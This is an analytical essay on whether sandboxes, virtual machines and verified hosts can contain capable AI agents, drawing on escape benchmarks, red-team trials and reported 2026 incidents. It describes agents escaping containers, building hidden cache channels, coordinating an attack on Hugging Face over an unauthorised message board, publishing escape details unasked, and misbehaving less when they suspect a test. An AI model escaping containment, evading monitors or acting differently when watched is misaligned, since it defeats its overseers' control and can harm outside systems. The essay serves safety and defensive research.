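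But Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a sensor in this way inside a simulation is practically impossible, because the programmers decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect it. Their search worked directly on physical circuits and could use every property of the metal and silicon. A simulated agent chooses numbers, and digital circuits suppress small electrical differences so that each number always gives the same result.

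The search also had a score after every attempt. An agent trying to send a radio signal from a sealed simulation wouldn't learn whether anyone had received it, so it couldn't improve by trial and error. It would have to work out the design of the hardware, the building and the receiver by reasoning alone. Sceptics who expect a superintelligence to do so are claiming that it could deduce a lot from very little evidence, and these circuits don't support that claim.

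Sending is still physically possible. A processor's power use and radio emissions depend on the data it handles, even when it runs the same instructions at the same addresses. A fixed schedule therefore doesn't remove this channel, which is why the Game of Life proof had to assume that the channel didn't exist. The practical defences are shielding, a steady power supply and distance from any equipment that might respond. Engineers can measure how much each defence weakens a signal, but only for the kinds of signal they know to look for.

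### Whether the gaps are closing

In software, developers are closing the gaps between the proof and the real machine. seL4's proofs extend to the machine code on some processors, and little unproved code is left in the kernel. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in unproved code of this kind, but their testing tools could detect 13 of them automatically. Proving a piece of code usually creates no new gap, apart from reliance on the proof tools.

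In hardware, the gaps between the proof and the real machine have mostly moved from one feature to another. Researchers studied shared caches first, then speculative execution, then processors that inspect the data they load. Rowhammer appeared in one generation of memory after another and then on graphics cards. Manufacturers keep looking for ways to speed up chips by using patterns in the data, and each such optimization can become a timing channel. They also pack memory cells closer together, which makes Rowhammer easier. As long as customers pay for speed and capacity, chips on the open market will probably keep getting new flaws of this kind.

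The designers of a simulation host don't have to use mainstream commercial hardware. They could choose an older type of processor that doesn't execute instructions speculatively, run only the simulation on it, refresh its memory more often than necessary, and put it in a shielded room far from other equipment. This would remove most of the known hardware flaws instead of patching them. Unknown physical effects would remain, but the agent would have few ways to cause them, and almost nothing nearby could respond to them.

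Such a machine would be slow. If it performed 100 million simple operations a second and each cell needed about 30, it could run the million-cell Game of Life at roughly three steps a second. A neural network with eight billion parameters needs at least 16 billion operations to write one token, which would take the machine at least 160 seconds. Yu and colleagues' encrypted computation is faster, at just under 100 seconds. Connecting thousands of these processors would speed up the neural network, but it would also add the communication equipment and shared memory that the designers had tried to leave out.

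## Whether hardening keeps pace with capable agents

Developers run their agents on fast commercial servers rather than on slow machines built for the purpose. They keep the agents in containers or virtual machines and repair flaws as people find them. Such a host stays secure only if someone repairs each flaw before an agent uses it. The tests and incidents of 2026 give direct evidence of how often flaws are repaired in time.

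### Exploits without intent

Search programs exploited faulty simulators long before any AI could reason about computers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who use evolutionary search, the method that produced Bird and Layzell's accidental radio. One search had to find a way to brake landing aircraft gently. It found a force so large that the simulator couldn't store the number and recorded it as roughly zero, which earned a perfect score. In another, programs played a kind of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program evolved to play extremely distant squares, and its opponents crashed when they ran out of memory trying to represent the board.

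The braking program got a false score but changed nothing outside its simulation. The game player breached the first premise, because its moves stopped another program, which the rules of the game gave it no way to do. Neither search had any information that it was running on a computer, so Cannell's uninformed agents could cause the same kind of accident.

Language models can look for openings deliberately. ZME Science's *Chat GPT's new O1 model escaped its environment* describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model, whose hacking exercise had failed to start, got the answer through the computer running the exercise. The testers had misconfigured that computer, so the third premise, that the actual machine matches the specified one, did not hold. OpenAI replied that its security did not depend on the barrier o1 had crossed.

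### Containers with known flaws

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how well models find such openings. The researchers built 18 tasks, each with a secret file outside a container that had a deliberately planted weakness. A virtual machine enclosed both, so an agent that got out of the container still couldn't reach real systems. The agent had a command line and was told to escape, but not how. Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete them.

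The largest models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, where the tasks would take a professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts.

The two rounds are not quite comparable because the newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the older ones. Part of the improvement may come from this larger token budget. In the first round, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against treating a container as safe because an agent with a small budget failed to escape it.

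An agent can also score low because it stops trying rather than because the container is strong. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27 per cent of its attempts, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. In 92 per cent of its failures, GPT-5.2 had stopped trying before it ran out of tokens.

In all 14 of its failed attempts, Mythos Preview made the sandbox unresponsive. If it made the planned 90 attempts, it escaped in about 84 per cent of them. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure for the agent, because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. A test of whether a host is unhackable has to count a crash as a success for the agent. An agent that crashes the host has changed something outside the simulation, so the first premise has failed even if no secret got out.

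Every container in the benchmark had a deliberate weakness, so the results can't show whether a container without one would stop an agent from escaping. The benchmark mainly tests the third premise, by measuring how reliably an agent finds a configuration mistake or an unrepaired flaw. UK AISI stresses that the easier mistakes are common in developers' tools and hastily built tests. The benchmark's builders made some too. During development, models found four unintended ways to the file, which the researchers had to close one by one.

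Marchand and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises treating a hypervisor as the bare minimum and putting any container inside it.

### Virtual machines under attack

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) tests that minimum. A researcher at the security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in computer security, to fetch a file from outside a virtual machine. The researcher counted three failures of the ordinary virtual machine, although the first only crashed the host. The researcher updated the host's software after each round. The agent worked for up to about 12 hours with little guidance, and the researcher mainly had to restart the computer when it froze.

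The third premise, which covers maintenance, failed in the first two rounds, and the first premise failed in the last. In the first two, the agent used flaws for which repairs existed but had not reached the researcher's machine. Attackers can learn from a repair where the flaw was, and this agent needed only about an hour to build an attack for which no public example existed. Before the last round, the researcher built the virtualisation software from its newest source code and left out every unnecessary feature. The agent then combined three flaws that had no repair with a fourth that developers had fixed without recognising it as a security problem. Even perfect maintenance would have left the three unrepaired flaws in place.

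The agent also tried to exploit the hardware of a computer whose owner had switched off the usual protections, but it found the results too unreliable to use. This is one attempt by one model, but it fits the earlier argument that hardware flaws are harder to exploit than software flaws.

The same agent then failed to escape from a minimal virtual machine, though the host crashed. Trail of Bits calls the virtual machine a substantially harder target but says the agent might have escaped with more time. The crashes came from flaws that already had fixes, so an up-to-date host might have avoided them, but a host that an agent can crash is not unhackable by the strict definition.

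The test covered one model on one computer, and the agent started outside the virtual machine with access into it, which is easier than working from inside. The researcher accepted that risk because any final attack could be checked for cheating. Even so, the result gives some practical support to *SideKernel*'s argument for minimal virtual machines, which had rested on counting barriers. It also separates minimal virtual machines from ordinary ones, which developers have tended to group together. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent lists both in a single row and rates their isolation "Excellent (with correct setup)".

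In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model left a restricted sandbox and reached the internet in a test that told it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). It then published details of what it had done on several websites, which nobody had asked it to do. The first premise failed in this test, and the model's behaviour afterwards is a reason not to rely on an agent to stop once it has completed the escape it was asked to attempt.

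### OpenAI's attack on its own infrastructure

In late September, while OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, it set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems. Their objectives were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between isolated agents. OpenAI says in its 23 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the agents found escapes from virtual machines but no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice.

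OpenAI made the agents' task easier in several ways. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and received its code and configuration details, which an agent in a simulation would normally not have. Some tests also gave an agent full control of its host machine at the start, to see whether the outer defences would still hold. A good result under these conditions would be stronger evidence of security than a good result against an agent that had to work everything out from inside.

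Agents in separate minimal virtual machines also passed secrets to each other, partly through a shared cache. Timing channels of this kind bypass the virtual machines' isolation without breaking it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agents to communicate and, in most of the tests, either pointed them to the channel or supplied a method. Most of the channels were slow.

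Maurice and colleagues had already sent data between virtual machines this way in 2017, at higher speeds. What is new is that AI agents can set up such a channel, though mostly with help. This counts against the first premise wherever several agents run on one machine, and the channel violates Babcock and colleagues' requirement that simultaneous tests stay separate. An agent that runs alone on a host has no cooperating partner to exchange data with.

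### Which premise failed in the incidents of 2026

In all these tests, people asked the agents to escape or to communicate. The incidents are better evidence of what goes wrong when nobody asks, and most of them did not start at the sandbox boundary.

In July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation used a previously unknown flaw in a connected service to leave their sandboxes and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had connected the service and given it limited internet access so that agents could install software. The service was part of the designed channel and therefore part of the trusted computing base, though an inventory of the sandbox might easily have left it out. The first premise failed in that service, so a better hypervisor would not have helped.

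By 4 July, the agents had overloaded the service so badly that it stopped working. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and similar credentials, and later rebuilt the service. The agents then broke into Hugging Face through what OpenAI's technical report calls a separate and previously unknown vulnerability. Fixing the weaknesses the agents had already used therefore did not protect the company from a new one.

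*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate all of them from one another. Many had received a task that was accidentally impossible, and they began looking for a way to cheat. Hibbard's and Armstrong's agents were supposed to have no reason to leave their simulations, but the impossible task gave these agents a reason, even though their goal concerned only the test.

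OpenAI strengthened its defences after July, but on 20 September one of its research agents reached the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to have no connection. It asked a public chatbot at least 20 questions, including one about the capital of France. A configuration mistake had left the opening, so the third premise failed. The tripwire that Babcock and colleagues wanted was in place and detected the agent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have. Someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later.

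OpenAI also describes an internal model that took an hour to get around a sandbox so that it could publish a result. OpenAI had told the model to post only to an internal messaging system, but the task's written rules said to post publicly, and the model followed the written rules. The sandbox had an exploitable flaw all along, and it had held earlier, less persistent models only because they gave up sooner.

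Anthropic's cases had a simpler cause. In July, the company announced that during security exercises, Claude models had reached the systems of three outside organisations from environments that should have had no internet connection. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* calls these escapes, but also quotes Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left internet access available. The models had no barrier to get through, and Anthropic's instructions had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic says none of the models deliberately tried to escape.

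The company's count later rose to four incidents, all from environments built by the same partner. Anthropic also searched its records more broadly, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. All four are failures of the third premise, because nobody had set up the isolation that the specification called for. Trying to contact an outside computer from inside the environment before the exercise began would probably have revealed this, whereas a proof about a hypervisor would not.

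UK AISI's case differs because the institute deliberately left internet access on. According to OpenAI, whose models were being evaluated, the institute wanted the agents to find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. The internet was therefore part of the designed channel, and the host worked as its operators intended. The second premise failed because what passed through the channel was not harmless.

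Information can also leak into a sandbox without the agent escaping. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a sandboxed agent on the institute's research platform that identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial measures to prevent this. None of the four premises forbids such leaks, but Chalmers and Cannell both need to keep an agent ignorant of its makers, and this agent learned about them from traces they had left in its surroundings.

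### How often agents try to leave

In November, Anthropic published figures from Siren, a test of how often its models leave a sandbox when they can. Anthropic built 26 sandboxes, each with an easily found weakness, and put something useful for the task outside, such as a file or a password. A second sandbox around the first kept the models away from real systems. Anthropic ran six models, without the safeguards of its commercial products, through more than 1,700 scenarios. The models received routine maintenance work, which they sometimes couldn't finish without leaving. Some instructions urged them to hurry or to search everywhere, but none gave permission to leave.

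The company's announcement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reproduces, says that recent models "accessed, tried to access, or looked outside the sandbox" in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They misused what they found much less often. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives a fuller breakdown:

| Models | Misused what they found | Raised the possibility of a test in their reasoning |
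|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% of scenarios | 29 to 36% for this model and Mythos 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | As above |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6 to 1.6% | 43 to 67% |

The fall in misuse is large, but the last column makes it harder to interpret. The models that misbehaved less also suspected a test more often, and Anthropic's researchers don't know whether the models' caution came from that suspicion or from training. One researcher thinks extra training on unsupervised tasks could be the main reason. If suspicion made the models cautious, the misuse rate could be higher in ordinary work, where they would have less cause to suspect a test.

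The models left the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often when the researchers described it and listed six rules, such as not reading the host's files outside the workspace. Even with these rules, the four newer models left in about 2 per cent of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 left in nearly a quarter. Giving the models a tool for reporting weaknesses to the people in charge of the sandbox also reduced the number of exits.

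Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that the scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in everyday use. But if a developer ran 10,000 agents that met a comparable temptation, even a misuse rate of 0.6 per cent would mean about 60 cases. The first premise allows none. Exame also reports that Anthropic warns customers in its documentation that a model's behaviour is not a security control.

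### AI on the defenders' side

An AI that can find flaws in a host for attackers can also find them for the people who repair it. Trail of Bits reported the new flaws its agent had discovered, and developers had fixed some of them by the time the company published its account. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual machines after testing its research systems, and added checks for secret cooperation between agents. Such repairs also benefit other users of the same open-source software. Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that the tools it built around its models had made the company far more secure than it could have become without them. That is the company's own judgement, and Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

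Defenders have real advantages in this contest. They have the source code and the configuration, can run as many agents as they can afford, and don't need to hide. Their disadvantage is that they have to find every flaw an attacker might use. Suppose a host has *n* exploitable flaws. The defenders have repaired each one with probability *q*, and the agent finds each one with probability *p*, independently of the defenders. The chance that the agent finds at least one open flaw is

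1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *q*))ⁿ

If a host has 100 flaws, defenders repair 90 per cent of them, and an agent finds 10 per cent, the chance that the agent finds at least one unrepaired flaw is about 63 per cent. If the defenders repair 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. If the host is small enough to have only five flaws, the chance is about 5 per cent, even if the defenders repair only 90 per cent. In this example, making the host much smaller helps more than a tenfold cut in the share of flaws left unrepaired.

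In practice, the attacker and defenders don't search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the defenders do better than the formula suggests. But when a new model first runs, only weaker models may have examined its host. OpenAI's teams of testing agents included an upcoming model and an internal one, which narrows the gap. However, an agent that wanted to escape could search for flaws as its developers asked and leave one out of its report. Darya Kaviani, who co-led the Siren work, expects models to keep finding unknown flaws as fast as companies strengthen their systems.

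Some engineers had already chosen smaller hosts before the July incident. The Stack reports that Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI argued at a conference shortly beforehand that minimal virtual machines were clearly better for agents than containers or gVisor. He worried that an overzealous model might try to take control of its system to be helpful. Trail of Bits also recommends minimal virtual machines, with a time limit and a clean environment for every run. A time limit would help most against attacks that take many hours, as the last escape from the ordinary virtual machine did, and least against a configuration mistake that an agent can find in minutes.

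Formal proofs would help defenders more than faster repairs would, because a proof rules out even flaws that neither attackers nor defenders have found. The obstacle has been the labor involved, which came to 11 person-years for seL4's first correctness proof. If AI did nine-tenths of that work, people would need about one person-year to do the rest. Whether the AI might be hostile would matter less here than in the search for flaws, because a small program can check a finished proof, whereas nobody can easily check that a list of flaws is complete. The breakout tests don't measure how close AI is to doing this work, because they tested how well models find flaws, not whether they can prove that none remain.

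Hardening takes time away from research. OpenAI says that it paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it again, which caused great cost and delays. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that failures have become steadily less likely, but that the damage one could do has grown because engineers now routinely give Claude access they would have refused a year earlier. If the chance of a failure halves while the possible damage triples, the expected harm rises by half.

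### The host that nobody has tested

No published test appears to have set a capable agent against a fully verified host. The container benchmark and the Trail of Bits trial both ran on Linux, whose kernel is far too large for anyone to have proved correct. Their results are good evidence against relying on such hosts to contain a powerful agent, but they do not contradict Tegmark and Omohundro, who never claimed that unproved software could contain one.

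Many of the incidents could have happened even on a verified host. A verified kernel would have delivered the agents' requests to OpenAI's flawed service, as its specification required. It would have let traffic through Anthropic's open connection if the configuration allowed it, and through UK AISI's connection because the institute wanted it. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so it does not rule out the cache channel. Of the failures described here, a proof of the kernel and hypervisor would most clearly have prevented those that Trail of Bits found in those components.

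The agents in these tests also had far more freedom than most simulations would give them. They could write and run programs, and most knew what kind of system they were attacking.

A useful trial would give a capable agent complete control of one compartment on an seL4 machine, along with the source code and the list of assumptions behind the proofs, and ask it to change another compartment or send it a signal. A failed attempt would add only a little to seL4's existing record, but if the agent succeeded, the experimenters could find out which assumption was false or whether the proof itself contained a mistake.

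## How much weight a safety argument can put on the host

If an agent failed to break a verified host in such a trial, its developers would still have to decide what they could safely run on that host. They could base the safety argument entirely on the host, so that nobody would need to know what the agent wants. Or they could treat the host as one protection among several and look for other reasons to think the experiment is safe.

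### What a safety case contains

Engineers set out arguments of this kind in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. A safety case starts from one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For a simulation, the main claim might be that running a particular agent in a particular world for six months is acceptably safe. The four premises would come directly below it:

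| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The host confines the agent to the designed channel | A machine-checked proof, attempts to break out |
| What passes through the channel is harmless | A simple checking program, a short list of permitted answers |
| The actual machine matches the specification | Hardware tests, a check of the configuration before each run |
| Nobody opens the host | Rules that require several people to agree, drills |

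The main claim needs all four, so a strong proof for the first can't make up for weak evidence about the last. Developers can also add separate arguments, for example that the agent has no wish to escape, or that staff would notice an escape in time to stop it. Harm would then require both the host and the other protections to fail.

When Anthropic sketched some safety cases for its own models in 2024, it used the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which ties the claim of safety to a given use in a given environment. The company thought that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. It wrote that a safety case would ideally support an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

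A safety case also has to state which attackers the host is meant to resist. The best-known scale for this is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND. It has five security levels, from level 1, which protects a model's parameters against amateurs, to level 5, which protects them against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The scale is still in use, and the 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is named after the top level, which current AI processors don't yet support. RAND ranked human thieves, so developers who apply the scale to a simulation host have to judge which of those thieves their agent resembles, and revise that judgement with each new model.

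### A theorem that rests on a sealed room

One theorem about AI safety relies almost entirely on confinement. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019, published at an AI conference in 2020), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter design an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). They argue that it would keep working on its task even if it became omniscient and saw exactly how to take over the world.

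BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator:

1. The operator starts an episode, and the door locks.
2. At each step, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen. The operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
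4. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it. A time limit ends any episode that goes on too long.

BoMAI chooses actions to maximize its reward in the current episode and gives no weight to later episodes. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until all the rewards for that episode are fixed, so money, allies or computers outside the room can't increase that reward. Hibbard's cut-off similarly removes the motive to bribe users, but he kept them from looking at the simulation until it had finished. BoMAI's operator can question the agent throughout the episode, but has to stay confined with it.

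This argument shows only that influence outside the room is useless to BoMAI. BoMAI also has to believe this, and it learns how the world works from experience. Suppose it considers two hypotheses about its reward. The first is that the reward is the number the operator enters, and the second is that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything BoMAI has seen. If BoMAI believes the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would later change the stored number.

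Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving such hypotheses less initial credence. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts BoMAI's observations and rewards. The program may use only ℓ cells of working memory while predicting an episode, but its memory between episodes is unlimited. BoMAI's initial confidence in a program is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. A program that tracks outside events during an episode has to use some of its ℓ cells to do so, while one that treats the outside as frozen can update it between episodes without using any of them. If β is one half, twenty extra cells reduce the initial confidence in a program by a factor of about a million, other things being equal.

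They call a program benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's own actions in that episode have caused. An agent that plans with a benign program has no reason to interfere with the outside world. The theorem is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a benign program) → 1

For any target short of certainty, such as 99.9 per cent, some penalty is therefore severe enough to reach it. The proof combines three facts:

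- BoMAI's predictions about the consequences of its own behaviour eventually become accurate.
- An accurate program that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate program does. This is an assumption.
- With a severe enough penalty, BoMAI probably stops choosing programs that need more memory than the perfectly accurate one. If the accurate program starts with 1,000 times the combined weight of all those larger programs, the chance that BoMAI returns to one of them again and again is at most 1 in 1,000.

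Suppose BoMAI kept returning to programs that were not benign. Any such program it chose late enough would be accurate, so it would need more memory than the perfectly accurate program. But by then BoMAI has stopped choosing programs that need that much memory, which is a contradiction.

Little evidence supports the assumption about memory. Cohen and colleagues found that, among successful programs on a public leaderboard of control tasks, those for larger environments tended to use larger networks. The widest layer had 8 units for a pendulum and 1,600 for a two-legged walker on a difficult course. They present this as a sign that researchers could test the assumption, not as a settled result.

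They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some of the early episodes. No real computer could run BoMAI, however, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. The theorem also sets no limit on how many episodes pass before BoMAI becomes safe. For the early episodes, they argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. That seems likely, but it is not part of the proof.

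### What the room has to guarantee

The theorem assumes that no information leaves the room while the door is closed, that the computer runs a formally verified operating system, and that nobody has tampered with the machine. The room must also confine the operator, who talks to the agent and could carry its messages out.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a design they think a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete layers, and a metal cage blocks radio waves. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall. The operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware, and enters text by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the installation. Cohen and colleagues describe the danger to the operator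 as much smaller than the danger to a coal miner or an astronaut.

At least one solid support has to cross the vacuums, and vibrations could travel along it. The design dampens these vibrations and adds random noise to mask the rest, which limits how much information can escape during an episode to a chosen number of bits. The remaining possibilities are more exotic. For example, the operator could in theory signal by moving around and blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

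This design depends on a list of the ways information can cross space: vibrations, pieces of matter, light and gravitational waves. As with Lampson's list of leaks, the design protects only against what is listed, but a list based on physics is much less likely to have gaps than a list of operating system features.

A leak matters most if it works in both directions. Suppose BoMAI could get a message out during an episode and someone outside could raise its reward before the episode ended. BoMAI could then gain reward by influencing the outside world. The perfectly accurate program would no longer be benign, and since it can't need more memory than itself, the assumption about memory would be false. The theorem would then give no guarantee. BoMAI might still never find the leak, because a simpler program that omits it would predict equally well until someone used the leak. If signals could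 get out but nothing could come back in, BoMAI would still have no incentive to send any, although an accidental signal could do harm.

Even if the room is perfect, the operator leaves it with an answer. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to be correct only as far as the operator can recognise a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because operators can learn from a faulty answer and ask for the best argument against the next one. That works for mistakes people survive, but not for something like Armstrong's flu cure that kills years later. The theorem removes one motive for causing such harm but doesn't make the answer safe, so the second premise still needs its own evidence.

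"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes more seriously the possibility of blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. The paper replies that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room. This reply is good as long as the operator knows which actions would serve the threat.

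### Multiplying the doubts

BoMAI's safety depends on several premises about walls, chips and memory, and so does that of any simulation host. If an argument needs ten independent premises and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90 per cent. Even if the premises are not independent, the chance lies somewhere between 90 and 99 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of the conclusion, the developers would need about 99.9 per cent confidence in each premise. Few people can honestly claim that about an unfamiliar processor or the future behaviour of their colleagues.

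A different calculation applies to a host that has no proof but usually holds. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of at least one escape in 100,000 runs is

1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.99995

which is close to certainty, and the developers should expect about ten escapes. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, they would need a chance of no more than about 1 in 10 million per run. Even that could be too high for a large developer. Anthropic reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts in its search for incidents, and if each were one run, a 1 in 10 million chance would give about a 60 per cent probability of at least one escape.

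Testing alone can hardly establish such a low rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million runs without an escape. The agents in those runs would also have to be as capable as the one the developers wanted to contain, and try as hard to escape.

### Why a proof survives repetition

If the premises of a containment proof are true, no sequence of actions lets the AI escape, so the risk of escape doesn't build up over repeated runs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this approach to the software through which AI agents act. It models the AI as a source that may produce any output the software can accept, and requires the layer around the AI to enforce its rules for every such output. The guarantee therefore needs no estimate of how often the AI misbehaves.

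What remains is the chance that a premise is false. That is a single fact about the machine, which doesn't change from run to run. Let *s* be the probability that all the premises are true, and let *p* be the chance of an escape in each run if one of them is false. Over *N* runs, the total risk is

(1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the risk never rises above 1 − *s*, which is about 9.6 per cent for the ten premises above. The table compares a host without a proof and a proved host whose premises might be false, with *p* equal to 1 in 10,000 in both cases:

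| Runs | Risk without a proof | Risk with a proof and ten premises at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.6% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 9.6% |

A very capable agent might find the false premise at once, and the risk would then be 9.6 per cent from the first run. The proof can't reduce that figure, because it depends on the premises being true. Moon and Varshney's guarantee, for example, covers properties that they can express using the events in their model, and somebody still has to show that the model leaves out nothing important.

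The comparison also assumes that the premises stay true. A processor's design stays the same between runs, but people may set up a new environment for each experiment, and memory chips age. If staff have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a connection open each time they set up an environment, the risk builds up over repeated runs just as it does without a proof. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations were failures of this kind. Developers who want the full benefit of a proof have to automate the set-up and check it before every run.

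### Layers that fail together

Most developers without a proof rely on several barriers. If each of two barriers fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. If the same cause always breaks both, they fail together 1 per cent of the time, so the second barrier adds no protection.

Real barriers usually fall between these extremes, and even a small overlap makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose each barrier fails 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause that breaks both. The barriers then fail together about 0.11 per cent of the time, nearly eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

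Barriers in a simulation host can share a kernel, a cache, an administrator or a supplier, and they face the same agent. An agent skilled enough to get through a container is more likely than average to get through the virtual machine around it, so two barriers that each hold against 99 per cent of agents may both fail against the same 1 per cent.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) gives an example of how a shared service can defeat many separate sandboxes. In a passage that Willison quotes, he recalls that OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that if the agents had email or shared documents instead of that store, they would have everything they need for a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer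 to the next. Strengthening each sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the messages travel through a service that every sandbox is allowed to use.

### What OpenAI and its critics accept

In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Bruce Schneier (2026) writes, "It won't work." He quotes the person who wrote up the Trail of Bits trial, who blames the large attack surface of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. Neither was judging a small, verified host. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that an agent that needs passwords, a network connection or fresh data to do its work has openings by design, which better software would not remove. The danger then moves from the code the agent runs to what it decides to send out.

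After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped treating its sandbox as sufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

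The guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the newest models, after analysing whether doing so is safe. Developers should also attack every service a model could reach during training. They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, which was one of Babcock and colleagues' requirements in 2016. The guidelines don't cover models after training, when companies use them internally or sell them.

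In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said more directly that the July attack showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone". OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and it keeps its most advanced training off the live internet. As a model gains access to the outside world, alignment and other controls have to take over. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development.

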